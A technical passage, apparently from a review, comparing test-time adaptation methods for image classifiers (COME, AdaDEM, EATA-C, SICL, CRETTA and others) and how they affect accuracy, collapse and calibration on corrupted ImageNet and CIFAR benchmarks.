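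The differences from the source model are small but all go in the same direction, and they agree with Tan and colleagues' finding that the continual setting harms confidence estimates more than accuracy. They also suggest that one global temperature could fix only part of the problem, because dividing all logits by the same number can lower average confidence but does little to rank wrong answers below right ones by confidence.

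In the same experiment, Tent was more accurate without resets (59.8%) than with them (52.8%). Most of the gain came from snow and frost. Accuracy on snow was 10.5% when Tent started from the source weights and 54.7% when it had already adapted to seven other corruptions. On frost, which came next, accuracy was 28.6% with a reset and 60.5% without one. A longer stream can therefore help if the model has partly adapted before it reaches a hard shift. Whether it helps or hurts depends on the order of the shifts and on the network.

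### Two incompatible results for SAR

Two papers report very different average accuracies for SAR in the continual setting, although both used ViT-Base and the same 15 corruptions at the highest severity. Tan and colleagues report 58.2%, and Zhang and colleagues report 30.4%.

SAR's results in the two papers diverged at frost, the ninth corruption. Over the first eight, from Gaussian noise to snow, SAR averaged 52.2% in Tan and colleagues' test and 53.2% in Zhang and colleagues'. On frost, it reached 61.2% in Tan and colleagues' test but only 26.5% in Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues' model had collapsed and never scored above 3.1% from fog onwards, which pulled down its average.

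The likely cause is SAR's automatic reset. Zhang and colleagues switched it off for their tests without resets between corruptions, while Tan and colleagues followed SAR's original settings, which include it. The timing is consistent with this, since all of the reset's benefit for the transformer in Niu and colleagues' ablation came from snow and frost.

The two teams' transformers also differ, which complicates the comparison. Both unadapted models average 39.8% accuracy, but on Gaussian noise Zhang and colleagues' model scored 35.1% and Tan and colleagues' 12.9%. On snow, Zhang and colleagues' model scored lower, at 24.5% against 43.4%. It was also more fragile on snow in the tests that started afresh for each corruption, where Zhang and colleagues kept SAR's automatic reset on. SAR reached only 23.3% in that test, compared with 56.9% in Tan and colleagues' version.

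Chance may also have played a part, since Tent did not collapse on Zhang and colleagues' stream even though it lacks SAR's filter and sharpness-aware step. Rerunning the stream with the automatic reset on and with several random seeds would separate these explanations. Until then, 30.4% is best taken as a result for SAR without its reset, and 58.2% as the result for the method Niu and colleagues proposed.

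## Losses that limit how confident the model can become

Filters, anchor penalties and resets leave the entropy loss as it is, so a model can still lower its loss on any image it learns from by becoming more certain. Several newer methods change the loss itself. Of these, COME (short for "conservatively minimising entropy") targets overconfidence most directly. It replaces only the entropy term in Tent, EATA, SAR and similar methods.

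### A share for "don't know"

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so a classifier can't express that it has too little evidence to decide. Zhang and colleagues borrow a remedy from subjective logic, a framework for reasoning with uncertain beliefs, which reserves a share for "don't know". With C classes, COME computes the shares like this:

1. Replace every negative logit with zero and take the exponential: αₖ = exp(max(zₖ, 0)).
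2. Subtract 1 from each αₖ. The result is the evidence for that class.
3. Add up all the αₖ to get the total S, and divide each class's evidence by S. This gives the belief in the class, bₖ = (αₖ − 1)/S.
4. Assign what remains, u = C/S, to "don't know".

The beliefs and u add up to one, and COME minimises their joint entropy:

H = −Σₖ bₖ log bₖ − u log u

The model's probability for class k is αₖ/S. This equals the softmax probability when no logit is negative, so COME can use an ordinary classifier without retraining it.

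Step 1 fixes a fault in the 2024 preprint, where Zhang and colleagues computed the evidence as exp(zₖ) − 1. A logit of −1 therefore gave evidence of −0.63 and a negative belief, whose logarithm is undefined. The published version sets negative logits to zero first, so their evidence is zero, but its pseudocode still omits this step. The fix slightly changes the probabilities. For logits of 2, 1 and −1, the top class gets 0.665 instead of softmax's 0.705.

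The table applies these steps to two pictures given to the cat, dog and fox classifier. One is clear and has the logits used earlier, and the other is faint.

| | Clear picture | Faint picture |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0 |
| Evidence | 6.39, 1.72, 0 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 |
| Total S | 11.11 | 4.00 |
| Beliefs | 0.575, 0.155, 0 | 0.162, 0.087, 0 |
| "Don't know" | 0.270 | 0.750 |
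| Confidence in "cat" | 0.665 | 0.412 |

A descent step on the new loss changes each positive logit in proportion to pₖ(log bₖ + H). This is Tent's update with the belief bₖ replacing pₖ inside the logarithm, so it raises only the logits of classes whose belief exceeds e^(−H). For the clear picture that cut-off is 0.38, so the cat logit rises and the dog logit falls. For the faint picture the cut-off is 0.48 and both beliefs are below it, so both logits fall and the share for "don't know" grows. Tent would raise the cat logit for both pictures.

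### Taking the logit length out of the gradient

Zhang and colleagues didn't expect this loss to be enough, because source models are often overconfident. This makes u small from the start, and entropy descent then favours the top class over "don't know". They therefore wanted to keep u within δ of its source-model value, u₀. Checking this directly would mean running the source model alongside the adapted one. COME instead divides the logit vector by its length and multiplies it by the same length, treating the second length as a constant. The logits keep their values, and no gradient flows through their length.

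This stops the model from lowering its entropy by enlarging all its logits while every answer stays the same, so the optimiser can gain only by changing the direction of the logit vector. For the clear picture, the push changes from +0.271 for cat and −0.222 for dog to +0.143 and −0.286. If the vector's length stayed at 2.24 throughout, the logits would end at 2.24, 0 and 0, with a confidence of 0.82. The faint picture's logit vector is only 0.58 long, so its confidence could not pass 0.47. Ordinary softmax could reach 0.89 and 0.51 at the same lengths, because it lets the other two logits go below zero. Ordinary entropy descent, which does not fix the length, would carry both pictures towards a confidence of 1.

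The shortcut also prevents the model from reaching "don't know" in the easiest way, by shrinking the logits. With the length of the logit vector held constant, the push on the faint picture is +0.135 for cat and −0.226 for dog, so COME sharpens this prediction too, within its low limit on confidence. COME is therefore less cautious than the "don't know" share suggests.

### Testing the bound

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on confidence. If u stays within δ of u₀, then

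confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (C − 1) exp(−C / (u₀ − δ)))

The more uncertain the source model was about an input, the lower the bound. However, the proof calculates u by dividing C by the logarithm of S, whereas the loss divides C by S. For the clear picture with δ at zero, the proof's u is 1.25, which gives a bound of 0.85, but u is a share of one and can't exceed 1. The u defined in the loss is 0.270, which gives a bound of 0.99997. With 1,000 classes, the bound is practically 1 for every input.

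A usable bound does follow from the definitions. Each αₖ is at least 1, so the top class can have at most S − (C − 1) of the total, and therefore

confidence ≤ 1 − u(C − 1)/C

This gives 0.82 for the clear picture. With 1,000 classes, the value is almost exactly 1 − u. If u stayed close to its source value, COME would cap the model's confidence on each input, as the theorem was meant to guarantee.

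The shortcut doesn't ensure that u stays there. COME treats the current model's logit length as constant, so it doesn't correct any drift from the source model's length. Because all images share the normalisation weights, an update that turns one image's logits can lengthen another's. Even for a single image, a step at right angles to the logit vector makes the vector slightly longer. One step of size 1 takes the clear picture's length from 2.236 to 2.259.

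The length of the logit vector is also a poor guide to u when there are many classes. If all 1,000 logits equal 1, the vector's length is 31.6 and u is 0.37. If one logit is 31.6 and the others are zero, the length is the same, but u is practically zero and the model is almost certain. COME removes the incentive to scale the logits, but on ImageNet the mathematics does not guarantee a useful limit on confidence, so the case for it depends on experiments.

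### Results on ImageNet-C

Zhang and colleagues tested COME on ImageNet-C at the highest severity with a ViT-Base transformer, resetting the model before each corruption. The table also gives the false positive rate, where lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy: entropy loss | Accuracy: COME | False positive rate: entropy loss | False positive rate: COME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 52.8% | 61.2% | 70.1% | 66.5% |
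| SAR | 54.2% | 64.2% | 66.7% | 63.8% |
| EATA | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.1% | 63.8% |
| CoTTA | 46.1% | 49.1% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| MEMO | 42.3% | 43.2% | 72.1% | 70.8% |

COME improved every method and added about a second to a two-minute run. Around two thirds of Tent's gain came from snow (10.5% to 58.4%) and frost (26.4% to 61.3%), two corruptions on which Tent had failed without COME. Tent gained 3.5 points on average on the other 13 corruptions. EATA, which was already stable, gained only 2.4 points.

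The false positive rates improved less. The source model's rate was 67.5% without adaptation, and Tent with COME was only one percentage point better. FOA, which adapts with an evolutionary search instead of gradients, matched the best COME results with a rate of 63.6%, though its accuracy was only 53.7%.

An ablation with Tent separates the two parts of COME:

| Version | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, worst corruption | False positive rate, average | False positive rate, worst corruption |
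|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy loss | 52.8% | 10.6% | 70.2% | 95.3% |
| "Don't know" share only | 52.7% | 10.4% | 70.0% | 94.9% |
| Length constraint only | 60.9% | 25.5% | 68.0% | 93.0% |
| Both | 61.2% | 51.7% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

The length constraint alone, applied to ordinary entropy, accounts for almost all of the average gain. This is strong evidence that the scaling route harms accuracy in Tent as well as inflating confidence. The "don't know" share has no effect by itself, but adding it to the length constraint roughly doubles accuracy on the worst corruption, so both parts matter for avoiding failure. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence from the averages for the constraint's value, because the worst-case columns depend on one or two corruptions.

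Other tests also suggest that COME's loss improves stability. When the model was not reset between corruptions and SAR's automatic reset was switched off, SAR collapsed at frost and averaged 30.4%, but it averaged 65.1% with COME's loss. EATA rose only from 65.2% to 66.3%. Zhang and colleagues also made three passes over the Gaussian noise images, in a setting that allows predictions to be made after training. Plain entropy minimisation fell to chance in the first pass, while Tent with COME reached 66.5% and then 69.2%. The two runs probably differed in more than the loss, since ordinary Tent reached 52.5% on these images in a single online pass.

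COME can still collapse if tuned badly. In a variant that gives the "don't know" term extra weight, accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 53.9% at the usual weight of 1 to 56.2% at 80, then dropped to 10.6% at 150. A user without labels wouldn't know at what weight the collapse begins.

### Does COME keep confidence honest?

In a test where half the images came from classes the model had never learned, COME lowered Tent's false positive rate by between 6 and 14 points, depending on the source of the unfamiliar images. Tent was close to 100% confident on nearly everything, while COME left a gap in confidence between correct predictions and the rest. On the same noisy images with no unfamiliar classes, COME raised the rate slightly, from 63.2% to 64.7%, so its advantage in the test was mostly in recognising unfamiliar images. COME didn't consistently help CoTTA, and raised its false positive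 rate on two of the five sets of unfamiliar images.

Zhang and colleagues report no ECE. The false positive rate hardly depends on the level of confidence, so a model could do well on it and still be 20 points too confident. There is some reason to expect better calibration than Tent's, because accuracy rises and nothing in the design rewards longer logit vectors, but there is less reason to expect good calibration. Zhang and colleagues concede that staying near the source model may help less when that model is overconfident. Source models often are overconfident under heavy corruption, as Kim and colleagues found with a ResNet-34.

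*ZeroSiam* targets the same growth in logit length by changing the architecture. It adds a small trainable component, called a predictor, to an otherwise ordinary entropy objective. The idea comes from self-supervised learning, where a network learns to match its outputs for two altered copies of an image. The network can match them perfectly by giving every image the same output, a failure called collapse. Processing the two copies differently prevents this, and the predictor creates the same kind of asymmetry without altered copies or extra passes through the main network. The method addresses collapse more than calibration, because it still minimises entropy.

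### Reweighting the two halves of entropy

Ma and colleagues stay closer to the original loss. They had split entropy into a term whose descent raises the leading logits and a term whose descent lowers every logit in proportion to its probability. Their decoupled entropy minimisation (DEM) multiplies the lowering term by a weight α and softens the probabilities in the raising term with a temperature. With the temperature at 1, the push on the leading logit is

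p(z − z̄ + 1 − α)

where z̄ is the average logit, weighted by the probabilities. At α = 1 this is Tent's push, which fades to zero as the prediction becomes certain. If α is above 1, it turns negative before that point. For example, suppose α is 1.3 and the remaining probability is spread evenly over 999 other classes. The push then reverses at a confidence of about 0.97, so the loss has a ceiling that Tent's lacks. The ceiling takes no account of how clear each image is, and 0.97 is far too high for heavily corrupted ones.

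In Ma and colleagues' tests with Tent, the best α was 1.0 with a reset before each corruption and 1.3 without resets. This fits the finding that sharpening accumulates over a long stream, although they chose α for accuracy. Their strongest version, DEM*, tunes both settings using labels for about 20% of the test data, so it shows what the loss could achieve but cannot be used without labels.

AdaDEM, their practical version, has no settings to tune. It makes two changes:

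- It divides each image's loss by the total size of the pushes that the raising term produces. This gives confident images more weight relative to doubtful ones.
- It replaces the lowering term with a running average of the probabilities for images that received the same predicted class.

AdaDEM behaves quite differently from COME, making confident predictions more confident and doubtful ones less confident. With two classes and a running average of 0.8 for the predicted class, AdaDEM pushes the leading logit up by 0.22 at a confidence of 0.99, about five times as hard as Tent does. At 0.6 it pushes the logit down by 0.10, whereas Tent pushes it up by the same amount. The running average is high for classes that are easy for the model, so it holds those classes back, which is why Ma and colleagues use it.

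The accuracy gains are nonetheless close to COME's. Both papers tested a ViT on ImageNet-C at the highest severity with resets, and their baseline results differ by at most half a point.

| Method | Ma and colleagues: entropy loss | AdaDEM | Zhang and colleagues: entropy loss | COME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 53.1% | 61.5% | 52.8% | 61.2% |
| SAR | 54.2% | 65.7% | 54.2% | 64.2% |
| EATA | 62.2% | 65.3% | 62.1% | 64.5% |

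One loss stops rewarding longer logit vectors and the other pushes hardest on predictions that are already near certainty, but these accuracies do not show that difference. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, and overlap for segmentation, but not calibration. They present AdaDEM's larger reduction in the entropy of pixel predictions as an advantage over the ordinary loss, but it could equally mean more overconfidence.

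AdaDEM also widened Tent's usable range of learning rates about tenfold. It did not improve DeYO with resets, which reached 62.6% accuracy with either loss.

### Entropy over a neighbourhood

In *Beyond Entropy*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) sampled points near each image's features. They found that, on streams ordered by class, Tent's loss could make the prediction for an image certain while nearby points got other labels. The model still collapsed when they adapted it only on images with low entropy but inconsistent predictions at nearby points.

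ReCAP replaces the entropy of one image with the average entropy over a bell-shaped region around the image's features, and a measure of how much predictions in that region differ from the prediction for the image itself. Sampling the region would be slow, so ReCAP minimises provable upper bounds on both quantities. It sets the shape of the region from about 500 source images. On 50,000 images, ReCAP took 116 seconds and Tent took 110.

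With images arriving one at a time, ReCAP reached 46.4% accuracy with a group-normalised ResNet-50 and 65.7% with a transformer, compared with 44.1% and 64.1% for DeYO. It beat the unadapted model on every corruption except defocus blur with the ResNet (19.4% against 19.8%). On mixed corruptions, ReCAP and DeYO both reached 59.4% with the transformer.

ReCAP stabilises the direction of the updates but doesn't restrain confidence. Both terms of its loss go to zero as a prediction becomes certain. In a two-class example, the term for disagreement within the region falls from 0.28 at a confidence of 0.5 to 0.05 at 0.95, so even the term meant to promote consistency rewards certainty. Hu and colleagues report accuracy in their comparisons.

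### Ranking predictions by difficulty

A model ought to be less certain when part of the object is hidden. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, build a loss on that expectation. Their method, REM, uses a transformer's attention to find the patches that probably contain the object and hides a growing share of them, for example none, 10% and 20%. Error and entropy both rose steadily as they hid more. REM then combines two losses:

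- A consistency loss trains predictions on heavily masked images to match those on less masked ones. The less masked prediction serves as a fixed target.
- A ranking loss applies only if the entropy of a less masked image is not lower than that of a more masked one by a set margin. It then lowers the entropy of the less masked image.

Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the entropy is 0.8 for the full image and 1.0 for the masked one. The ranking loss is then zero, so it does not push the model to be more confident on the full image. If the masked image's entropy drops to 0.85, the full image's must fall to 0.75 to keep the loss at zero. The consistency loss keeps pulling the masked predictions towards the full ones, so both entropies can keep falling together. The ranking loss therefore slows the growth of confidence but does not limit how high it can go.

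Over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions without resets, a ViT-B/16 adapted with REM had an error of 39.2%, compared with 51.0% for Tent, 45.2% for SAR and 55.8% for the source model. The same network trained on the true labels during the stream reached 35.7%. REM took 17 minutes, about twice as long as Tent but half as long as CoTTA. Without its two losses, the model collapsed early on the CIFAR benchmarks. The evidence that REM reduces overconfidence is mostly example images, where its entropy on doubtful images stays higher than Tent's. These illustrate the mechanism, but a few examples can't establish how confidence compares with accuracy.

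### Contrast with familiar images

Han, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation*, drop entropy altogether and measure calibration directly. Their method, CRETTA, works with an image's energy:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Energy is low when the logits are large, which can indicate that the image resembles the classifier's training data. It is the lowering term from Ma and colleagues' split with its sign reversed. Reducing energy raises every logit in proportion to its probability, so it also sharpens predictions. For the clear cat picture, one step of size 1 raises the confidence from 0.665 to 0.759, slightly more than Tent's step does. Minimising energy alone would therefore not prevent overconfidence.

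CRETTA pairs each test image with a familiar one from a small stored collection. It measures how far the test image's energy has fallen relative to the familiar image's, compared with the gap between them in the frozen source model. The loss is −log σ(l), where l is this relative fall multiplied by a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. Lowering both images' energy equally leaves l, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The update also weakens as l grows, because its weight is σ(−l), which starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 when l reaches 2.

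The table gives the ECE on three small-image benchmarks at the highest severity. TEA is an earlier energy-based method that has to generate artificial samples during adaptation.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 10.18% | 17.71% | 16.17% |
| Test-time normalisation | 4.85% | 8.32% | 13.66% |
| Tent | 5.49% | 8.93% | 13.82% |
| TEA | 3.83% | 7.68% | 13.84% |
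| CRETTA without the comparison | 5.57% | 11.61% | 16.21% |
| CRETTA | 4.15% | 7.99% | 13.52% |

Tent was worse calibrated than test-time normalisation on all three, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C. CRETTA was better calibrated than normalisation on all three and had a lower error than Tent, so its gradient steps improved accuracy without the usual loss of calibration. The margins over normalisation are small, between 0.14 and 0.70 points. In the row without the comparison, lowering energy alone left calibration worse than Tent's, which is consistent with the energy arithmetic.

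The comparison with EATA is less informative. EATA's error and ECE on CIFAR-10-C matched normalisation's to two decimal places, probably because its filters rejected nearly every image. The same apparently happened in Guha Majumdar and Saha's test, which used a redundancy threshold unsuited to ten classes.

On the full-size ImageNet-C, CRETTA's ECE was 2.69%, against 4.85% for Tent and 7.21% for TEA, whose errors grew over the stream. CRETTA also needed about an eighth of TEA's computation. On PACS, CRETTA's ECE was 35.99%, against 43.23% for Tent, which is still too high for the model's confidence to be relied on.

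Unlike Tent and COME, CRETTA needs images from the original domain or similar ones. In the main experiments, it stored 10% of the training data. Reducing this to 1% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 88.30% to 88.00%, and using CIFAR-100 images instead gave 88.20%. A user who lacks the training data may therefore be able to substitute similar images, at least when they are as close to the originals as CIFAR-100 is to CIFAR-10.

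## Setting confidence by agreement between perturbed predictions

COME and AdaDEM change how a model's probabilities determine the update, but they still rely on one set of logits per prediction, which can't separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Comparing slightly altered versions of the same model can help, because their predictions tend to disagree when the uncertainty comes from the weights.

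Suppose two versions of a two-class model classify the same picture. If both give each class a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty comes from the picture, which is ambiguous. If one gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives "dog" 0.99, the average is also 0.5 for each class, but the uncertainty comes from the weights. MIRA, a method of this kind by Kim and colleagues, distinguishes the two cases with mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 in the first case and 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 in the second.

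### EATA-C: training on disagreement

EATA-C, the successor to EATA from Tan and colleagues, keeps the two filters and the Fisher regulariser but drops the ordinary entropy loss. For each batch:

1. The full network classifies every image without computing gradients, and the user gets these answers.
2. The entropy and redundancy filters choose the images to adapt on. All chosen images count equally.
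3. A thinned copy of the network, which skips some layers at random, classifies the chosen images again.
4. The optimiser takes one step on the scales and shifts, using the gradient through the thinned copy only.

Let p be the full network's probabilities and q the thinned copy's. The target is a blend of the two, m = (p + (1 − r)q) / (2 − r), where r is a constant. The loss for one image is

L = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ) + α · S · H(q)

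with the Fisher penalty added on top. The sum is the consistency loss, and S is +1 if the two predictions have the same top class and −1 if they don't. The second term therefore lowers the entropy where the labels agree and raises it where they differ.

The full network gives the picture probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox. If the thinned copy gives 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2, and r is 0.2, the blended target is 0.433, 0.367 and 0.2. The consistency loss is then 0.017, compared with 0.058 if the target were the full network's own prediction. Tan and colleagues use the blend because a thinned network can't easily match the full one. The top class is cat for the full network and dog for the thinned copy, so the second term also pushes the thinned copy towards a less confident prediction.

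The consistency loss is zero whenever p and q match, whether both give the top class 0.5 or 0.99, so it doesn't reward certainty itself. That alone doesn't guarantee good calibration, since CoTTA's loss has the same property and its ECE still grew to 29% over a long stream. In EATA-C the two networks also share their weights, so a step that makes the thinned copy more certain can make the full network more certain too, and the full network supplies the next target.

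EATA-C's results are much better than CoTTA's. Over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, without resets, it reached 49.5% accuracy with an ECE of 5.7% on a ResNet-50. On a ViT-Base it reached 66.7% with an ECE of 5.1%, which is lower than the unadapted transformer's. Both ECEs are less than half of EATA's. Test-time normalisation was still better calibrated on the ResNet, but it was almost 16 points less accurate.

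With EATA-C, confidence still drifts without resets, but more slowly than with EATA. On JPEG compression, the last corruption, removing resets raised the ResNet's ECE from 2.4% to 3.9% with EATA-C and by 8.3 points with EATA. Stronger regularisation towards the original parameters can hardly explain the smaller rise. EATA-C gives the Fisher regulariser a coefficient of 0.1, compared with 2,000 in EATA. Even allowing for EATA-C's higher learning rate, its regulariser pulls a displaced parameter back at least 200 times more weakly at each step.

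The ablation, on the transformer with a reset before each corruption, points to the consistency loss instead:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy term only | 53.4% | 4.1% | 50,000 |
| Consistency loss only | 65.6% | 3.3% | 50,000 |
| Both | 65.9% | 2.5% | 50,000 |
| Both, with the Fisher regulariser | 66.4% | 2.6% | 50,000 |
| EATA-C (filters as well) | 65.9% | 3.3% | 32,364 |

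The consistency loss accounts for nearly all of the accuracy. The entropy term alone is about as accurate as Tent but has less than half of Tent's ECE of 8.8%, so raising entropy on images whose perturbed predictions disagree seems to restrain confidence. Adding the filters made calibration slightly worse, perhaps because the entropy filter discards the most uncertain images, whose predictions the entropy term would have made less confident.

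The strength of the entropy term isn't entirely clear. The supplement sets α to 50 for ImageNet and 500 for street scenes, but EATA-C leaves out the entropy term on street scenes, so α probably multiplies the consistency loss in the code.

EATA-C needs extra forward passes. On the ResNet, it ran 83,312 forward and 33,312 backward passes per corruption, compared with 50,000 and 29,721 for EATA. In the timing test that Tan and colleagues ran with a lower entropy threshold, EATA-C took 402 seconds, between the times for EATA and Tent, and was about 12 points more accurate than EATA.

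The consistency loss is also easier to tune than Tent. On Gaussian noise, its best accuracy rose from 55.8% with one step per batch to 58.6% with five, while Tent's accuracy fell to as little as 1% under some combinations of learning rate and steps. The calibration benefit is less uniform. On ImageNet-R, EATA-C cut the transformer's ECE from 5.0% to 3.9%, but the ResNet's ECE was 13.3%, close to the 13.4% with test-time normalisation.

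### Why a fixed temperature goes out of date

Temperature scaling is a simpler remedy that leaves the adaptation unchanged and corrects the confidence afterwards, but a temperature fitted before release is right only for the model and kind of data it was fitted on.

Suppose a temperature of 1.5 calibrates the source model. For the clear cat picture, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, it gives a confidence of 0.56. If adaptation then doubles the logits, the same temperature gives 0.75, and only a temperature of 3 would bring the confidence back to 0.56. A fixed temperature therefore becomes less adequate with every entropy step that enlarges the logits.

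Nam and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C and computed the calibration error separately for right and wrong answers. Both errors rose with the severity of the corruption. The error is 1 minus the confidence for right answers and the confidence itself for wrong ones, so heavier corruption lowered the model's confidence when it was right and raised it when it was wrong. A single temperature moves all confidences in the same direction, so raising it reduces the error on wrong answers but increases the error on right ones.

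Both problems probably contributed to the ECE of 51.7% that Tent had with a fixed temperature when the corruptions in CIFAR-100-C kept changing. The ResNet-50 was right 45.7% of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97%. The temperature can also change as the model adapts. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets it by matching the confidence of adapted predictions to that of unadapted ones, but this requires a source model whose confidence is well calibrated.

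### SICL: confidence from restyled copies

SICL, short for "style invariance as a correctness likelihood", discards the softmax confidence altogether. Nam and colleagues assume that the style of an image, such as its overall colour or contrast, shouldn't affect its class. A prediction that survives a change of style is then more likely to be right. SICL leaves the weights and the predicted class alone and works on top of any adaptation method:

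1. After the first layer, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel. These two numbers per channel represent the style, and the normalised pattern (f − μ)/σ represents the content.
2. It adds random noise to μ and σ, rebuilds the features with the content unchanged, and runs the rest of the network. It does this 20 times.
3. The share of these variants that keep the original class is the style agreement s.
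4. It then does the reverse, adding noise to the content and keeping the style. The share of these variants that keep the original class is the content agreement c.
5. The confidence is s(1 − c).

If 18 of 20 restyled variants and 4 of 20 content-damaged variants keep the class, the confidence is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The factor 1 − c, where c is the fraction of content-damaged variants that keep the class, lowers the confidence of a collapsed model. A model that predicts "geyser" for every input has perfect style agreement, but it also predicts "geyser" when the content is damaged, so its confidence is zero.

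The same factor can penalise good predictions. If an object is so clear that 12 of 20 damaged variants still get the right class, the confidence can't exceed 0.4. The size of the style noise depends on how much the channel means vary across the batch, so with a single image the formula as it stands gives zero noise, and every restyled variant equals the original.

Nam and colleagues tested SICL with five adaptation methods on two ResNets and two of them on a vision transformer. They compared it with four other corrections:

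- a fixed temperature, fitted on clean validation images;
- TransCal, which fits a temperature on training-domain images, reweighted to resemble the test data;
- PseudoCal, which fits a temperature on artificial examples made by blending pairs of images;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 20 times with a random 30% of its units switched off and averages the probabilities.

The table shows the average ECE. In the "changing" rows, corruptions arrive in stretches of varying length.

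| Data | Fixed temperature | TransCal | PseudoCal | Dropout | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, one corruption | 21.9% | 44.8% | 13.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C, changing | 18.3% | 48.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C, one corruption | 13.8% | 22.6% | 13.5% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, changing | 44.4% | 37.3% | 19.5% | 12.4% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption | 17.4% | 19.6% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
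| ImageNet-C, changing | 15.4% | 18.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

SICL had the lowest ECE in 63 of 72 comparisons. The paper's main figure is an average reduction of 13 points relative to the mean of four competitors, but TransCal's poor results inflate it. With Tent on CIFAR-10-C, TransCal had an ECE of 56.7% for a ResNet-50 that was right 77.1% of the time. Overconfidence can't produce a gap that large at this accuracy, since confidence can't exceed 100%, so TransCal must have flattened the predictions until the average confidence was only about 20%. Compared with dropout or PseudoCal, SICL lowers ECE by about 7 points, which still halves the error.

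Some entries in the table look unreliable. On ImageNet-C, ten of the twelve individual results for the fixed temperature are identical to the decimal in the two streams, although the accuracies differ. With the transformer, SICL's results for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are also identical when the corruption stays the same. Copying errors are the most likely explanation. They don't cast doubt on the ranking on the ResNets, where SICL has a large lead on the CIFAR data, but they make the ImageNet-C rows weaker evidence.

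These figures also aren't comparable with those for EATA-C. Nam and colleagues' formula computes the calibration error within each batch and then averages over batches, so each confidence bin holds few predictions. For six predictions with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.5, the gap between confidence and accuracy averages 16 points by chance alone.

The experiments support the distinction between style and content. Averaging over content-damaged variants gave calibration errors more than four times as high as averaging over restyled ones. Nam and colleagues argue that dropout also does badly because switching off units at random destroys part of the content. Perturbing features in the ResNet's fourth block, which carry more content, raised the error sharply too, while perturbing any of the first three blocks gave similar results.

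SICL needs about 40 extra passes through nearly the whole network for each image. Using fewer passes gives a rougher estimate, but with five variants of each kind, its ECE was still below 10%. The confidence can also help adaptation. When Nam and colleagues used it to filter handwritten digits out of a stream of CIFAR-10-C images, the accuracy of SoTTA, an adaptation method for such mixed streams, rose from 75.4% to 76.4%.

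### Weighted Flips: accuracy from changed answers

Press and colleagues also measure agreement between a model's predictions before and after adaptation, and use it to estimate the model's accuracy on a whole dataset without labels. They view entropy minimisation as clustering, so they expect adaptation to change few predictions if the source model already groups the images well, and many if it groups them poorly.

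The method, Weighted Flips, records the source model's predictions on 1,000 images, adapts the model for 1,000 steps with RDumb, and classifies the same images again. Each image whose class has changed adds its initial confidence rank, from 0 for the least confident image to 1 for the most confident. A flip of a confident answer therefore counts for more. A fitted curve turns the total x into an estimate of accuracy in per cent:

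f(x) = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66

If 300 images flip with an average rank of 0.4, x is 120 and the estimated accuracy is 42%. With no flips, the estimate is 75.7%, roughly what a ResNet-50 achieves on clean images. Press and colleagues fitted the curve on labelled images from the clean validation set and the ImageNet-C corruptions set aside for tuning.

Across 23 datasets, the estimate was off by 5.75 points on average. The next best method was off by 8.17 points, and the model's average confidence by 26.02. Without refitting, the same curve gave average errors between 2.7 and 6.8 points for ten networks on a smaller group of datasets. Computing the estimate adds only 20 forward passes per 1,000 steps of RDumb.

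The most striking case is a set of images that people had altered to hide their content from classifiers. Average confidence differed from accuracy by 99.9 points, so the model was almost always wrong and almost completely sure. The Weighted Flips estimate was off by 4.6 points. Most of the answers evidently changed during adaptation, and the initial confidence did not indicate that they would.

Weighted Flips gives one number for a whole dataset, so it can show that a model is overconfident but not which predictions to distrust. It counts flips from the source model's predictions, so the number describes that model and not the adapted one.

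### When a wrong model agrees with itself

All these methods assume that wrong answers are less stable than right ones. This is plausible for errors caused by noise, which often leaves an image near a class boundary, but much less plausible when the model has learned the wrong rule.

In the linear bird classifier, for example, the logit is 3.8 for the misclassified landbird over water and 2.8 for the correctly classified waterbird on land. Adding sizeable random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the weights for shape and water flips the wrong answer in about one in 10,000 trials and the right answer in about one in 270. Perturbing the weights doesn't expose the error because the perturbed copies still rely on the water.

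Changing the style wouldn't expose it either if the water remains recognisable. The two predicted labels would match, so EATA-C would lower the entropy. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Nam and colleagues tested on data with such a misleading cue. Their benchmarks consist mainly of corruptions, which favour the assumption.

Weighted Flips estimated accuracy less well on harder datasets. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so no prediction can be correct, yet the estimated accuracy was about 18%. The largest error, 21.6 points, was on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. On both datasets, too many wrong predictions stayed the same during adaptation.

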